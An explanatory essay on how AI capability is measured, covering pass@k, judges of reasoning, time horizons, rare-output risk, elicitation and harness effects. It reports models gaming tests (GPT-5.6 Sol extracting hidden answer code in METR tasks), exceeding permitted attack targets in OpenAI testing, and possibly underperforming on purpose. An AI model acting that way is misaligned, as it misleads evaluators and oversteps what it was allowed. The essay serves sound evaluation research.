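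Wen and colleagues also explained how rewarding correct answers could improve a model's reasoning even if nobody checks it. Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer receives 0. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, unsound reasoning does so 20% of the time, and 30% of the model's attempts use sound reasoning. The average reward is then 0.41. Sound attempts receive more than this on average and unsound attempts receive less, so training makes sound attempts more likely. The researchers acknowledge that the argument fails if the model has a bad reasoning habit that often gives the right answer.

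However, CoT-Pass@K depends on the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used. They took 720 correct solutions, damaged them in various ways, and recorded how often each judge still approved them.

| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Judge used by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
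| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number altered in the middle of the working | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer made wrong | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges reacted to the altered number in the working. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 mostly checked whether the working agreed with the answer, and the original judge approved most wrong answers too. Taşaltı and colleagues also compared CoT-Pass@k with ordinary pass@k at k = 64. The judge lowered the score by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of models, but by only 4.1 for newer ones.

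Wen and colleagues' result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed. Altering a single number is a small change, so the judge may still notice larger errors, and they confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. But CoT-Pass@K alone cannot show how much of the trained model's lead is due to better reasoning.

Dragoi and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar mathematics problems, their base model solved 14.9% of the problems at least 20% of the time and 1.1% at least 80% of the time. The best trained model solved 33.6% and 23.3%, respectively. On one set of probability problems, the base model had an advantage only when the required success rate was below about 1%. The wider range that Yue and colleagues found may therefore consist largely of problems that a base model solves very rarely.

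### A threshold for having a capability

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, proposed explicit thresholds for deciding whether a model can solve a problem. They count a problem as beyond the model if its chance of success is below about 0.023, and as within its capability if the chance is at least 0.125. Anything in between is a transitional state. The lower threshold is roughly the highest success rate compatible with 128 failures in a row. The upper threshold is equivalent to an average of one success in eight attempts.

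Under these definitions, training can give a model a new capability just by making it more reliable at each step. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, far below the lower threshold. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, and the problem is now within the model's capability.

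Wang and colleagues invented problems in four algebraic systems, trained models only on single steps, and tested them on problems with two to five steps. The product of a model's success rates on the individual steps predicted its success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. They also found that training made the models worse at some problems, because it maximises the average reward and can weaken particular skills.

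The thresholds are useful because anyone can check a claim against them, but the result depends on how many attempts the tester makes. At a success rate of 0.0024, a tester has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. After seeing a success, someone who follows Yue and colleagues would say that the base model could already solve the problem, while Wang and colleagues would say that it could not, even if both agreed on every probability.

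The dispute is therefore partly about the word "capability" and partly about a factual question, whether training leads to solutions that the base model would not produce in any feasible number of attempts. Wen and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which training raised pass@k up to k = 1,024, so Yue and colleagues' findings do not hold for every training method. For the methods Yue and colleagues tested, the evidence favours the view that training mostly made rare solutions common, though a user who needs a correct solution today would still call that a new ability.

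### The most probable output or a typical one

All these measures count successes over many outputs. Another approach is to represent the model by a single output, but the most probable output, a natural choice, can be very unlike what the model normally produces. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its probability is less than one in 10²². A typical sequence has about 60 heads.

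In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued that a fault many researchers saw in machine translation models came from relying on the single most probable output, which usually has only a tiny share of the total probability. That output was often a poor translation, and sometimes an empty string, but samples from the same models reproduced many features of real translations. They recommended using the whole distribution, for example by sampling many translations and choosing the one most similar on average to the others.

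Majority vote applies the same idea to short answers. It groups all the strings that express the same answer, then estimates which answer is most probable. In the running example, this grouping can make "Sydney" the winner even though "Canberra" is the most probable exact string.

A sample can also misrepresent a model. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) treats a model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a little probability spread over everything else. Training produces this spread because it severely penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then appears. Top-p sampling and similar rules are meant to remove it. On this account, nonsense sampled from the many unlikely words is a by-product of training, and a truncated distribution better describes what the model has learned about language.

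Truncation is another idealisation. No cut-off can remove every bad candidate and keep every good one, so truncation also discards unusual but correct continuations. It also hides rare outputs that an untruncated system could produce. The most probable answer is a sensible summary when a question has one short correct answer, and a typical sample shows users what to expect from an essay. Someone worried about rare harm needs the whole distribution, including the improbable outputs.

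### Fifty per cent or eighty

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put this horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Horizons have since grown to at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable.

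A stricter success threshold gives a much shorter horizon for the same model. Success rates of 50%, 80% and 99% correspond to odds of 1 to 1, 4 to 1 and 99 to 1. Suppose doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes then has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are several times shorter than the 50% ones.

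The threshold can change which model ranks higher, because success rates fall faster with task length for some models than for others. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer 50% horizon than OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but a shorter 80% horizon. Dragoi and colleagues found a similar reversal between models trained with two methods, GRPO and GSPO, which had nearly the same pass@1 (17.9% and 18.0%). The GRPO model had more problems that it solved at least 20% of the time, but the GSPO model had more that it solved at least 80% of the time.

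A horizon is an average over tasks, so it does not distinguish a model that completes every one-hour task on half its attempts from one that always completes half of those tasks and never completes the other half. Both would have a 50% horizon of an hour. Retrying a failed task will probably help with the first model but not with the second.

### Outputs too rare to sample

High thresholds are hard to measure because failures become rare. Dangerous outputs that a model almost never produces are hard to measure for the same reason. If an output has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tester who sees no harmful output in 128 attempts can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 2.3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million attempts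 without a harmful output. At that rate, a service that answers ten million requests a day would still produce about ten harmful outputs daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to estimate such risks from smaller tests. For each request in a test set, they estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability was tiny. The highest of these probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so the researchers could extrapolate from a small test to the much larger number of requests after release.

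The method uses more information than a count of failures. A thousand requests may produce no harmful output, but it matters whether the riskiest of them had a one in a hundred or a one in a billion chance of producing one. But the forecast assumes that later requests will resemble those in the test. An attacker who searches for a wording that works, such as the Morse code request mentioned earlier, breaks this assumption.

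### The standard error of a score

Sampling also limits the precision of ordinary scores. If a model attempts each of N independent questions once and gets a share s of them right, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(s(1 − s) ÷ N)

If a model scores 50% on 30 questions, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the true figure for questions of the same kind could plausibly be as much as 18 points higher or lower. The tester would need 2,500 questions to reduce the standard error to one point.

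Repeated attempts help only with some of this uncertainty. Let V be the variance of the success probability from one question to another, W the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, and m the number of attempts at each. The standard error is then

standard error = √((V + W ÷ m) ÷ N)

Model A has a V of zero and a W of 0.25, while model B has a V of 0.25 and a W of zero. Suppose the ten questions are drawn at random from a large pool on which each model behaves in the same way.

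| Attempts per question | Standard error for A | Standard error for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 points | 16 points |
| 10 | 5 points | 16 points |
| 100 | 1.6 points | 16 points |

B gives the same result on every attempt at a given question, so only adding questions can make its score more precise. A tester who counted 100 attempts at each of ten questions as 1,000 independent results would report a standard error of 1.6 points for both models, which would be far too small for B.

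Taşaltı and colleagues avoided this mistake by following Miller's 2024 framework, which treats questions as the unit of sampling. They repeatedly drew random sets from the original questions and recalculated the result. The effect of the judge on scores was 19.7 points for the older models (95% interval 16.4 to 23.0) and 4.1 points for the newer ones (2.7 to 5.5). The intervals are far apart, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the drop.

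Of the three gaps described earlier, a standard error covers only the one between a sample and its distribution.

### What transcripts add to pass or fail

A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including any working and any use of tools. Reading transcripts can change how researchers interpret a score. Li and colleagues gave a model further training, and its score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14. The outputs showed that the model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, so the lower score did not show that its reasoning had become worse. A setting used in the further training had stopped it from learning when to output the marker that ends a text. After Li and colleagues corrected the setting, the score rose to 66.44 with the same training data, which was higher than before the further training.

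Transcripts can also reveal differences in ability between models that all answer correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment on questions that the best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. The researchers used only transcripts of correct answers, so scores could not distinguish the models. A language model compared the transcripts in pairs and judged which showed more ability. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions.

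The predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, about 5.3 times lower than the 1.37 of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. That baseline was easy to beat because it ignored that new models are usually better. Scoring transcripts one at a time did not do significantly better than the baseline. Hiding the models' reasoning increased the error three to four times in programming, cybersecurity and science.

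These results are compatible with the finding that judges overlook errors in working, because a judge can recognise a more capable model from its general approach without checking each step, even when the working contains a mistake. Transcripts are therefore useful for comparing models but less reliable for confirming that a particular argument is correct.

The method also failed on new kinds of model, because the judges had learned what ability looked like in older ones that worked differently. It badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for other models released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning only roughly halved the error.

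## What each description implies for evaluation

The right choice among these measurements depends on what somebody will do with the result. A government may want to know whether a model could ever carry out a cyberattack. A company that plans to put a model in charge of refunds needs to know what the model usually does. A scientist may ask whether the network represents a rule of grammar, and a buyer may only want to know which of two models is better.

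| Question | Description that fits | What to measure | Error from using the other description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it ever do this? | Idealised competence | Best results after a serious search for good conditions, and their cost | Taking a low average for an inability |
| Will it usually do this? | Sampled behaviour | Success rate over all attempts, under the conditions of use | Taking the best result for the normal one |
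| Does it represent this? | Competence, as a claim about the mechanism | Activations, and what happens when researchers change them | Taking right answers as proof of a mechanism |
| Is it better than another model? | Either one, if it is the same for both models | Both models under comparable conditions | Crediting a model with an advantage that came from its set-up |

### Could the model ever do it?

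In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, reported that a model had completed a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts. This success rate is low, and it is also imprecise, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But a model can be dangerous even if its success rate is low and uncertain, because an attacker who fails can try again. With a 30% chance each time, the attacker would need between three and four attempts on average. The failures matter only if a failed attempt is expensive or alerts the defenders.

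AISI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 78%, so the experiment is also some evidence of what the model usually does on that network. It does not show what the public can do with the model, because AISI tested versions without the released models' guardrails.

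GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. We can conclude less from its failures than from Astra's successes, because it might have succeeded with another set-up. AISI therefore stressed that its results show only the models' minimum capabilities. A model may also underperform on purpose, so its score can be too low even when testers have removed every obstacle they know of.

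The word "ever" still needs a limit, since a model gives some probability to any string its tokens can form. For danger, the sensible limit is the money, skill and number of attempts a realistic attacker would have. The evaluator is therefore asking about competence under the best conditions such an attacker could arrange, which is why the $168 is an important part of AISI's finding.

Rules for developers use much the same description. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), developers who sign must test for serious risks with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which means trying thoroughly to find the conditions under which a model performs best. They must match what a realistic misuser could get out of the model, and test it with the tools it will have in normal use. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (2025), OpenAI committed to approximating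 the full capability that an adversary could extract, by combining a version of the model that rarely refuses with the best available supporting software.

OpenAI also classifies models under such rules by what they can do. In its safety report for GPT-6.2, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. It rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI then adds safeguards, which reduce the harmful outputs users can obtain but don't change the classification. If a developer instead classified models by how often the public version did harm, it could lower a model's rating by adding a filter, even though anyone who stole the weights could still use the ability.

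### Searching for the upper limit

Elicitation can be as simple as rewording a prompt or adding worked examples, like those that helped the language models with nested sentences. Testers can also give a model better tools, or more computing power to reason for longer or make more attempts. When GPT-6 Astra could run code while playing unfamiliar puzzle games, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat and then modelled the guards' movements. Testers can also train the model further, but this raises a separate difficulty.

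METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation separates elicitation from measurement. Staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose suitable software to run it and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Keeping the sets separate makes it harder to tailor the software to the tasks that decide the score. METR also checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

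OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an elicitation experiment. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. The score compares how many actions a model needs with how many people need. GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly, and OpenAI's researchers found two likely reasons in the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

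The revised harness changed both settings by keeping the earlier reasoning and replacing a long history with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about one sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The weights were the same in both runs, and neither change gave the model any information about the games. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had more ability to learn such games than its first score suggested. However, OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and it didn't report separate scores for the two settings, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

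### When fine-tuning reveals an ability

Fine-tuning is further training on a relatively small set of examples. If a model succeeds at a task only after fine-tuning, it may have already had the ability or learned it from the examples. Researchers disagree about whether to call such an ability latent or absent before fine-tuning. In some cases, a tester can tell which happened by comparing what the examples contained with what the model can do afterwards.

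Suppose a model replies to Finnish sentences with more Finnish, but the tester wants English translations. The tester fine-tunes it on 200 Finnish sentences, containing perhaps 1,500 different words, paired with their English translations. If the model can then translate texts that use thousands of other Finnish words, it must have learned those words earlier, and the fine-tuning mainly showed it what to do. If it can translate only the words in the 200 sentences, it probably learned them from the fine-tuning.

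This comparison works less well for general methods than for vocabulary. The small network on the 113-hour clock learned its rule from the training sums themselves, so success beyond the training examples does not always mean the model already had the ability. A better test would be to give the same examples to a second model that is similar except that its earlier training left out the subject, though such a model rarely exists for a large commercial one. If the second model improved just as much, the examples were enough to teach the ability.

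For a danger threshold, it may not matter whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it, because an attacker who has the weights and can afford the training ends up with a capable model either way. It does matter whether the training examples contain the dangerous knowledge. If they do, the attacker already had that knowledge, and the experiment shows little about what the model adds, just as a test shows little when the prompt includes the answer.

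A company that uses a chatbot through a website should ignore the fine-tuned result, because its customers will never use that version of the model.

### Will it usually do it?

To predict how a model will behave in deployment, a tester should sample its behaviour with the same instructions, tools, filters and spending limit it will have there. The test questions should also resemble the real ones, a property Harding and Sharadin call ecological validity. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, for example, the test should contain many such reviews.

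Even a realistic average can mislead someone with a particular task in mind. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. So it did not have an even chance of completing every task of about that length. A company would therefore do better to try its own tasks several times each than to rely on the average.

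METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can mark. In METR's follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports newer measurements that include longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, models are still improving quickly but remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful.

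"Will it usually" is also the natural question to ask about unwanted behaviour. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond the target they had permission to attack when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released version, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement in propensity on that test, but it does not show that Astra could never do it. The result is also hard to interpret without the number of cases, since even none in 100 would be compatible with a rate of nearly 3%.

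### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

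| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The same set of runs can give very different success rates, depending on how the tester treats cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester discards the runs with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

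The lowest figure is the most useful to someone who wants work done within the rules, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless to them. The highest figure measures the model's ability to pass the tests by any means. It is a poor measure of programming skill but might interest a security tester, because finding a hidden answer file or a bug in a test environment is also an ability.

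Discarding the runs resembles Harding and Sharadin's rule of setting aside outputs that are not directed at the task, but a model that copies the answer key may pass their behavioural test. A new task comes with a new key, so the model's output changes when it should. To detect the copying, a tester would have to change the key but not the task. If the key wrongly gave 58 for 23 + 34, a model that adds would still answer 57, while a model that copies the key would answer 58.

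The rule also has the weakness described earlier, that a model can gain by cheating on tasks it would otherwise fail. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes the tasks it cannot do. In METR's case, discarding runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval was so wide. A more promising approach is to repeat those tasks after closing the loophole or stating the rules more clearly. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so changing it might produce more attempts without cheating.

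METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is reasonable, but it assumes that the model was not far ahead of the trend, which the time-horizon test was supposed to check. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

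### Two Erdős problems, or five

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and since late 2025 AI companies and amateurs have announced AI solutions to some of them. Such announcements show that a model could solve a problem at least once, but they are poor evidence of how often models succeed, because people rarely publish their failures. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported on a database of recorded attempts in which only one or two per cent succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

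Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test that gives a model one attempt at each problem. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, within limits of $300 and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none.

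Epoch AI's staff then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting these, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Five better describes what Astra could do, and 3% better predicts what happens if somebody gives it a problem of this kind and $300. But the chance of success was not 3% on every problem. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports 172 failures on 56 of the others, or about three per problem. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, so these results don't show that any particular problem on the list is beyond Astra.

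Reaching the higher count also cost more per solution. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solution.

Even whether the score was two or three solved problems depended on Astra's prices. OpenAI had not yet published them, so the harness calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed from the score a $405 disproof of problem 1, which dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. They admit that the correction is imperfect, because Astra paced its work using an incorrect budget display. If OpenAI halved Astra's prices, the same proof would count, although the model would be no better at mathematics.

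The test may also understate mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean is an auxiliary demand. An OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem in an 18-page argument, but expressing the result in Lean later took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the argument used.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and under any budget, so comparing it with Astra's 3% does not show progress on the test. The published solutions do create a problem for later scores, because new models may train on them. Epoch AI proposes comparing such models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

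### Does the model represent it?

Scores are indirect evidence of what is inside a network, even under good conditions, as the copies of BERT with the word-matching shortcut showed. Harding and Sharadin point out that a tester can define success by a model's internal states instead of its outputs, for example by requiring it to represent a certain property of the input. The evidence then has to come from probes and, better still, interventions.

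The choice of harness can affect how much of a model's reasoning evaluators can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses that let the model carry information from one action to the next. In the Standard harness, the model chooses what to write in notes that anyone can read. Astra's notes recorded positions, rules and ordered plans in its own shorthand, and ARC Prize concluded that Astra had built a compact model of each game. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model's hidden reasoning also carries over, and ARC Prize cannot see it.

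Because the notes are visible, a researcher could change one coordinate in a note and see whether Astra's next actions went to the wrong place. If they did, that would show the model was using the note and not merely writing it. ARC Prize reports no such experiment, so the notes are only suggestive evidence of how Astra chooses its moves. The Standard harness is more useful for investigating this, even though Astra scores much lower with it.

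Comparing a model's repeated successes can also reveal something about its methods. After a first look at Astra's solutions, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three different arguments (six tokens of three types, in the terms used earlier), while the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. Astra's success on problem 74 therefore did not depend on finding one particular idea, which the pass rate of 6 out of 6 does not show.

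The opposite mistake is to use internal evidence to predict what users will get, since a probe can find a correct answer that the model does not give them.

### Is it better than another model?

On the same ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

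| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning and summarises long conversations, but it mattered a great deal with the Standard harness. More effort didn't always help there, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

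The disagreement is partly about which ability the games should test. If choosing what to write down is part of learning a new game, the Standard harness tests it properly and 62.7% is the relevant score. If that choice is an auxiliary demand, like having to sit an exam from one page of notes, the Provider Adapter removes it and the result shows that Astra can learn these games almost perfectly. ARC Prize reports both scores, using the Standard harness to compare companies' models through the same simple interface and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. People who use Astra in OpenAI's own products are probably closer to the Provider Adapter setup.

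The worst misreading came from comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement over Sol, but the other 37 points of Astra's 99.9% came from the harness. OpenAI's experiment had already shown that Sol also gained from retained reasoning and compaction, but its 38.3% was on the public games, so it can't be compared directly with Astra's 99.9% either.

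Testing every model with the same harness can still be unfair, just as using the same prompt can. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, would allow general settings that every customer can use and that the developer did not create for the benchmark, but not software built to solve it. He accepted that companies might then use different settings, if they clearly report the settings and the cost. This seems right for comparing products. For comparing weights, each model would need a similar amount of elicitation, which is hard to measure and which outsiders can seldom provide.

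Effort settings cause a smaller version of the same problem. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that testing time was short, so Anthropic's model ran on ARC-AGI-3 only at its "high" setting, where it scored 30.2%. Astra's best Standard score is 32 points higher, but its score at "high" is about 25 points higher. Even that second comparison is rough, because the two companies may not mean the same amount of computation by "high".

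Showing that a new model is more capable than an older one requires giving the older one a fair chance at the same problems. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős posed 80 years earlier, and many people took this as evidence of a jump in ability. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that a longer search or better elicitation might explain the result, and that a mathematician had since reproduced it with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. The objection is a good one, although the mathematician already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have helped in writing the prompts. A fair control would give both models the same problems, prompts and budget, without telling either whether a conjecture is true or false. The FrontierMath Erdős run came close to this, and only the newest model solved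 any of the problems.

### What a report has to state

A reader can tell which question a score answers only if the people who publish it describe how they obtained it. They should state at least the following:

- The model version, including whether it was a pre-release copy or lacked the safeguards of the public one. AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, do not apply directly to the model that customers use.
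- The harness, with its tools, its prompts and its treatment of memory. Without this, nobody could reconcile 62.7% with 99.9%.
- The budget in money, time and text tokens, and the prices behind any limit in dollars.
- The number of attempts at each question, and whether the score counts one success, the average or success every time. Willison mentions that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of analysing software. If the attempts were independent, its success rate on a single attempt could be anything from 70% to 99.2%.
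- The success rule, including what happens to cheating, refusals and unfinished runs. On its leaderboard, ARC Prize marks tasks as incorrect when a model does not produce a complete set of outputs, so a crash can look like a lack of ability.
- The elicitation effort: what the testers tried, for how long, on which practice tasks, and whether every model in a comparison received the same treatment.

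A sufficient statement of GPT-6 Astra's result on the Erdős problems might be "A pre-release version, working alone in Epoch AI's published harness with one attempt, $300 and up to 72 hours per problem, produced a verified Lean proof or disproof for 2 of 68 open problems." This is much longer than "3%", but nobody could read it as the most Astra can do or as its chance of solving problem 74.
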